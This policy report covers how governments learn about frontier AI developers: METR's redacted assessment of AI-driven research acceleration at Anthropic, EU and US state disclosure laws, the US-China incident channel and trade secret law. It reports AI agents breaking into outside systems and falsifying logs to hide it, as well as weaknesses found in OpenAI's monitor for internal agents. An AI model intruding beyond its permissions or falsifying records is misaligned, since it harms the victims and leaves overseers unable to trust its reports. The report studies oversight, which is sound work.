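| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records, monitors and staff | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI has not attested to and Apollo cannot confirm |

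### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative result of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone outside the company has prepared for them.

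METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

The data covered most of what a foreign intelligence service would want to know about a developer's progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, with sample tasks, along with past figures for the efficiency of its algorithms, measures of training compute in many areas of its work, staff numbers, and records crediting particular advances to particular people. Other records showed how much code the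 whole company and some of its research teams produced, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and often met the two researchers it considered best informed about the question.

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some subjects altogether. Midway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on that split.

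*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not use the unreleased models itself and did not ask to. METR could explain why progress had sped up because it saw inside the company, but it had to rely on Anthropic's own test results for the abilities of the newest models. Officials at CAISI and UK AISI usually see the model but not the inside of the company.

### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

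METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before.

Anthropic's progress on the index is now an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

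METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, which put internal and released models on the same timeline. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

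The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are. When METR varied its method, the results ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore make an acceleration likely but leave its size very unclear.

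The comparison period is another problem, because an ordinary pace after October 2025 would look like a surge if Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly before then. METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent surge a measurement error, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

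METR also considered other evidence, including some it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies only to tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can check. The models may have improved more slowly at work in which the hard part is deciding what to do.

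### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would still have worked at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. The 80 percent figure is METR's judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

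The interviews help explain how such a speed-up might work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly assisting human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though some staff saw early signs that this was coming.

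Employees thought AI made a much bigger difference to their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and making individuals more productive doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait a week for chips to run it.

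### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it kept for the embedded team in October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, has said the study began well before the embedded placements and is separate from them.

Anthropic left METR's overall conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not veto the redactions, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made them and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It did so in a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

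The omitted intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress would help a reader decide whether better methods were really behind the rising scores. METR was able to say that it saw no sign that a serious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, would slow progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that statement. METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, so an outside expert who saw the same analysis might well disagree.

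METR complained that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. It also admitted that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Publishing the evidence would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other experts join the debate.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions were extensive and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details behind the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which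 would increase the risks that worried METR if competitors followed it. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

His argument is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which could show competitors where to put their effort. It is less convincing for forecasts, since a competitor cannot build anything from a prediction that Anthropic's next model will score well. A forecast might still reveal when to expect that model, which is commercially useful but has little to do with safety. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions protect the public rather than only Anthropic's lead. METR, which saw all the material, reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

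It is also unclear whether Anthropic could make the same redactions under the October terms. Estimates of algorithmic progress are not customer data or legal advice, and they need not reveal a model's architecture. But Anthropic named training information as commercially sensitive when it announced those terms. The embedded team's first report should show how narrow the redaction categories are.

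### Two versions of one risk report

Careful wording can also keep the public from learning what a company knows. Anthropic said in a risk report published in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

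METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This was consistent with the public statement that the figure was below two, but a reader with only that statement could reasonably have guessed 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

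The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anyone relying on the public report had less reason to suspect this and could not hear it from METR until November.

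### What a foreign government learns from the public version

A foreign official can learn much from METR's public assessment about the pace of progress at Anthropic that she could not learn by testing released models. The scores of the internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Satellite images of data centres would not have revealed the change in pace either, since growth in training compute did not cause it.

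She also learns when three of the internal models finished training. METR reports that training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4, using code names that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic was therefore finishing a major training run roughly every month or two, and METR's readers knew about the latest one within weeks. Few other public sources give a foreign government such recent information.

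The published scores combine many skills, so they don't show how good the models are at hacking or at helping to design a weapon. There is no public forecast of what the next model will do. METR also did not ask how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

The findings may not apply to other companies. OpenAI could be speeding up more or less than Anthropic, and a Chinese developer with fewer chips might gain less from AI assistance if its researchers have to wait for computing time. To judge whether the findings apply elsewhere, the official would need to know what drives the speed-up at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of that evidence.

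A foreign government that is trying to catch up can still use the unredacted material. It now has an independent judgement that heavy use of AI in research is worthwhile, and that Anthropic found a way to make progress faster without speeding up the growth of its training compute. Neither finding explains how to reproduce these results, but both could help a state-backed developer decide where to spend its money.

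Congress could subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Mowshowitz supports the idea and also wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. A foreign parliament has no such power over a company in San Francisco, but its government could ask Anthropic for a confidential briefing or ask the American government to share what it learns. If the foreign government instead persuaded a METR researcher to reveal the redacted passages, it would be inducing a breach of confidence.

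### Criticisms of the placements

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the METR team at Anthropic is far too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those examiners' teams are much larger. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss things as a result. He would still rather have them there than not. In the same article, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the placement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

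METR's November assessment suggests that a small team can answer a well-chosen question. METR used fewer than half as many people as the embedded team, and it got a useful result because the assessment covered a single question and two senior Anthropic researchers helped find the data. Krell's objection is stronger against the embedded team, which has to look for problems that nobody has pointed out to it. Even if its six members found no problems, a company of that size could still have some.

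Other critics object that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic could have refused METR entry, and it did cancel the check on how it divided its compute. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

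METR appears to be independent. It relies on donations, not fees, and it told readers that Anthropic had removed the best evidence and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. It published this in the month when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But this independence depends on the character of one organisation. A developer that disliked the outcome could pick a more lenient evaluator next time, and neither the pledges nor the Accord would prevent it.

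Goodfire's position at OpenAI is harder to defend as independent oversight. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives.

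Mowshowitz calls all four of OpenAI's choices good, but his main complaint is that access to selected material falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim about the Accord plausible but reads the omission as a retreat. He hopes the programme will be a first step towards what Altman promised.

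OpenAI's approach has some logic. Evaluators who see only what they need have fewer secrets to leak, and a company may answer a narrow question more fully if it knows where the questions will stop. In a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, METR had already used limited access to find weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

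The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what the evaluator needs. METR can search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run freely, but a problem in a smaller run would fall outside its first assessment. An evaluator with an employee's access might find that problem while looking for something else. Foreign governments have the same difficulty with the resulting reports, because OpenAI and its evaluators have already chosen the questions.

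## Disclosures required by law or agreed between governments

Embedded evaluators work under contracts the developer has signed, so the developer has a say in what they examine. A law can require a developer to answer questions it would rather avoid and set penalties for refusing. What a foreign government learns depends on who receives the answers.

Some laws require developers to publish information, which anyone can read, including foreign officials. Others require them to report confidentially to a regulator. These reports usually contain more, but a foreign government can see them only if the regulator is allowed to share them. Governments can also agree to give each other information directly. Only the receiving government gets it, and must decide whether to believe it.

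The European Union is unusual because it is a foreign government to every American and Chinese developer but also regulates those that sell in Europe.

### How the EU questions foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The documentation covers the training method, main design choices, compute used, training time and energy consumed. Analysts who rely on satellite images and company filings can only estimate most of this.

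The act puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An open licence does not exempt a model from these duties, as the Arabic news site Arab48 points out. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it needs a reason.

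Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

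A developer that refuses to answer, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

On paper, this is far more than a foreign government can get by testing a model as a customer, but the Commission may not be ready to use all of it. In September 2026 it was still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

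Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data that they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Britain could in principle learn about an American developer this way, but no such agreement on AI seems to be public.

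### The requests of August 2026

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In some requests, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how they use independent evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. More than 30 companies received a different request because they had not published a detailed summary of their training data. They had to supply one and explain how they comply with European copyright law.

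The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests without naming the recipients in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents about incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

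Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, and that the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, however, the Commission asked the group of more than 30 about training data and copyright. It is therefore unclear whether any Chinese developer has had to explain how it protects its models.

Lawyers may also reasonably question how binding the letters were. Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information", but warns that they were not as simple as their title. Under separate rules for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies and misleads the Commission. Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to supply the information, and the act allows fines for failing to do so. A developer that treated the letter as optional because of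 its title would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

By mid-October the Commission had published none of the replies. Other governments had learned which subjects concerned the Commission, but nothing about what the developers had told it.

### What if a developer stays away?

A developer that does not offer a model in the EU does not have to answer questions about it. Meta came close to this in 2025, when its licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model family, withheld the right to use the models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company takes on the developer's duties, but it can answer few questions about the model because it did not train it.

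Leaving Europe would cost a large developer a lot of revenue, so few are likely to do it just to avoid paperwork. A developer would lose less revenue by selling ordinary models in Europe and keeping its best one in-house. The act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also says that the duties on models should not apply to a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

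The summer's incidents, which happened while the companies were testing their agents, may show how much this exemption covers. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the act applies to them. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If so, the Commission can ask how a developer handled a dangerous model before selling it. Otherwise, it may have to wait for the release, which would leave it with no authority over a model that never goes on sale.

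A government can monitor developers this way only if they want to sell in its market. The Chinese government cannot use it against Anthropic or OpenAI, which stay out of the Chinese market.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure the weights of unreleased models, and manage the risks of using their own models internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

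Some of the information foreign governments most want goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but not to foreign governments under that provision. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

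The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Under it, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign government worried about proliferation would want to know about the theft long before anyone was harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

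The table compares the California and New York laws with AB 2013, an older Californian law on training data.

| Law | What developers publish | What only officials receive | What developers may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
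| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar safety framework | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Trade secrets |
| AB 2013 (California) | High-level summary of training data | Nothing | No exception for trade secrets |

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators could check a suspicious redaction later. Foreign readers cannot check the redaction, but they can see from the description that something was removed.

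The thresholds also leave out some foreign developers. DeepSeek used about a thirtieth of California's compute minimum for V3. Zhipu's prospectus implies that its 2024 revenue was around $44 million, less than a tenth of the state's revenue minimum. Alibaba and ByteDance easily exceed the revenue minimum, but California would find it hard to enforce the law against a company that does little business there. Beijing therefore learns more about American developers from these laws than Washington learns about Chinese ones.

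### When disclosure takes a company's property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that a trade secret can be property for this purpose.

Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides, and said the data had cost it more than $23 million. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on whether the law had guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data.

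Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. No such guarantee existed before 1972. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose the data but applied anyway because it wanted to sell in the United States. The Court noted that the company could instead have kept its secrets and sold only abroad. Even for the protected years, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

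The same reasoning would probably apply to AI. If Congress required developers to report their training compute, promised to keep it secret, and later decided to publish the reports, it might have to pay for the secrets it had already collected. If the original law had stated that officials could publish the reports or share them with allies, a developer would have a much weaker claim. A legislature that wants foreign partners to benefit from the reports should therefore say so in the original law.

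But warning companies in advance does not protect every disclosure law. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The court agreed with the tobacco companies that publication would take their property, even though the state had made disclosure a condition of selling cigarettes there.

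### xAI against California

Developers are now testing these limits over California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required a public summary of the data behind generative AI systems offered to Californians. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their size and type, when the company collected them, and whether they include personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that developers do not have to disclose model weights, source code or every detail of the architecture. CAIDP also thinks removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It argues that without data transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this. A high-level summary might not be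 detailed enough to show it.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries instead of joining the fight.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers two versions of xAI's property claim. The first is that California appropriates the company's secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for a trade secret. The second is that the law reduces the value of the secrets so much that it amounts to a taking. To decide the second claim, a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

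Hattingh doubts that a summary reveals much, since a company can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. But he finds xAI's position stronger for past models, because the law covers models released since January 2022, and a company can no longer avoid disclosure by choosing not to sell them. He also thinks that confidential disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public need. That would suit xAI better, but foreign governments would not be able to read what was disclosed.

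In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the ruling found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, appeared sceptical of its case, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

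A recent decision about climate reporting may matter more for frontier AI than the case about training data. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, because it found that these probably violate the First Amendment (Mayer Brown, *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling*, 2026).

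AB 2013 resembles the part that survived the climate ruling, because it requires facts about a company's own work. SB 53 also requires companies to publish risk assessments, and a developer might argue that these resemble the part that the court blocked. California could reply, with good reason, that preventing mass casualties is a weightier purpose than informing investors, and that SB 53 lets companies redact their secrets. Hattingh, writing before the climate ruling, expected laws like SB 53 to withstand a property challenge better than AB 2013 for these same reasons. But redaction only answers the property objection, so a developer could still object to compelled speech. If a court struck down the public reporting requirement, foreign governments would lose more than American officials, who could still receive reports in confidence.

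### Can American officials tell their allies?

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) prohibits US federal employees from disclosing a company's secrets, whether by publishing them or by revealing them privately to a foreign official. An offender faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from the job. But the act forbids disclosure only "to any extent not authorized by law".

The Freedom of Information Act lets almost anyone, including foreigners, request federal records. Intelligence agencies cannot release records to foreign governments under the act, but that bar does not apply to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. A foreign embassy could therefore request CAISI's test reports, though the department could withhold the useful parts under the act's exemption for confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, information has generally qualified for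 this exemption if the company actually keeps it private. The Trade Secrets Act usually requires agencies to withhold information that qualifies.

Officials can still inform allies if the company consents or another law authorises it. The law allows the Food and Drug Administration, for example, to share some confidential company information with foreign regulators that promise in writing to protect it. There seems to be no equivalent for AI, so CAISI depends largely on developers' consent. When it tests a model jointly with UK AISI, the developer can give both institutes access, which largely avoids the problem.

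General conclusions are easier to share. American officials could tell British officials that they expect AI models to get much better at hacking within six months, without naming a company or explaining how they know. The British would have to take this on trust, since sharing the evidence would reveal the developer's identity and perhaps its methods. Even a conclusion shared without evidence could be a trade secret if it could only be about one company.

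### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", or SI. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

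In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were Chinese, but might not meet Chan's.

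Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it never received. California and New York require such reports for their own purposes, but the two national governments would need countrywide systems, an agreed threshold and technical staff to handle the messages.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits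 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange could show how seriously each side tests its models without revealing any model's score.

The meeting on 19 November produced less than this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), drawing on Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither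 side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* that when reporters asked what that meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. There was no public sign that the leaders had agreed on what counts as an incident or put the channel into operation.

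### Why neither side can check the other

Suppose AI agents from an American developer enter a Chinese power company's network, and Washington says it was an accident. Beijing can examine the damage on the affected computers. To find out whether anyone ordered the attack, it would need the agents' instructions and activity records, which the developer holds. These records could also reveal how the developer builds and monitors its agents, so the developer would resist handing them over. The Straits Times reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

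A government might unknowingly give another government a false account if the records it relies on have been falsified. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

Access to the original records, or a visit to the developer, would help. Inspection treaties provide for such visits, but neither the United States nor China has offered anything similar for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each government has reason to suspect that the other would use technical details from an incident report to compete.

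### When silence pays

A developer that thinks only about money will report an incident if

cost of reporting < probability of discovery × penalty for silence.

Suppose a company has annual revenue of 20 billion dollars and expects an honest report to cost it 50 million dollars through lawsuits and a delayed product. Under the AI Act, its fine could reach 600 million dollars. If it expects the maximum fine, reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above about 8 percent. SB 53 limits penalties to 1 million dollars per violation, so avoiding a single fine would not justify the cost of reporting even if discovery were certain.

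Real companies have other reasons to be honest. California protects some employees who report serious dangers, and a company caught hiding an incident could lose customers and be sued by its investors. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. California's penalty is probably most useful for starting a public scandal, so it depends on an insider being willing to talk.

Misleading statements are harder to deter than failures to disclose. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled its research pace was accurate, although its private central estimate was just under double. A regulator would struggle to prove that such wording breaks a rule like this. The Commission can instead request the underlying estimate if it knows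 enough to ask for it.

Governments face no fine for withholding a warning from each other, so they will report when silence would endanger themselves. If an American AI agent has shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing will notice anyway, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. If an American developer's internal model has escaped its controls but harmed nobody outside the company, Washington would gain little from telling Beijing and would reveal that the developer has a very capable model. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident, but not often, because after a few false reports the other side would stop believing true ones.

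The channel could therefore help both countries in a crisis even if neither learns from it how far the other's developers have got. It covers only the United States and China, however. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and the September agreement would not require either country to warn Australia of a similar breach in future.

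## Trade secret law and improper acquisition

If a developer leaves a fact out of its public reports and its home government has no right to share it, a foreign government can still look elsewhere, for instance by studying overhead photographs or asking former employees. Trade secret law determines which of these attempts are wrongful. The American rules matter most because they protect many of the leading developers and prosecutors have already used them in a case about AI.

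When someone takes a trade secret, US federal law lets the owner sue and lets prosecutors charge either theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, or economic espionage, under section 1831. All three actions rely on the definitions in section 1839.

### What makes something a trade secret

The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information, in any form, so in principle the law treats memorising a secret the same as copying it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

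Before 2016, federal law protected information as a trade secret only if "the public" did not generally know it. Congress then replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information. A training method that most frontier developers already use is therefore no longer a secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The recipe for an internal model easily meets both conditions, and its test scores probably do too. The outside of a finished data centre does not, because anyone can see it. Safety incidents are harder to classify. A developer may want to hide that its agents escaped from a test, but that fact alone is mostly embarrassing and would not help a competitor build anything. The logs of the incident are more likely to contain trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements usually cover both the fact and the logs, so an employee who reveals only that the incident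 happened may break a contract without revealing a trade secret.

### Proper and improper means

Section 1839 defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition".

Reverse engineering is the study of a product to learn how it works. American law accepts it even when the product contains its maker's secrets, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook. Otherwise, owners of trade secrets could have a permanent monopoly on an idea without publishing anything. An inventor who wants to stop everyone else from using an idea must publish it in a patent, which expires after about twenty years. A trade secret can last forever, but the law protects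 it only against wrongful taking, which doesn't include working the idea out for oneself.

A government may therefore download an open-weight model and examine how it works, and it may use a training method its own scientists discovered by experiment.

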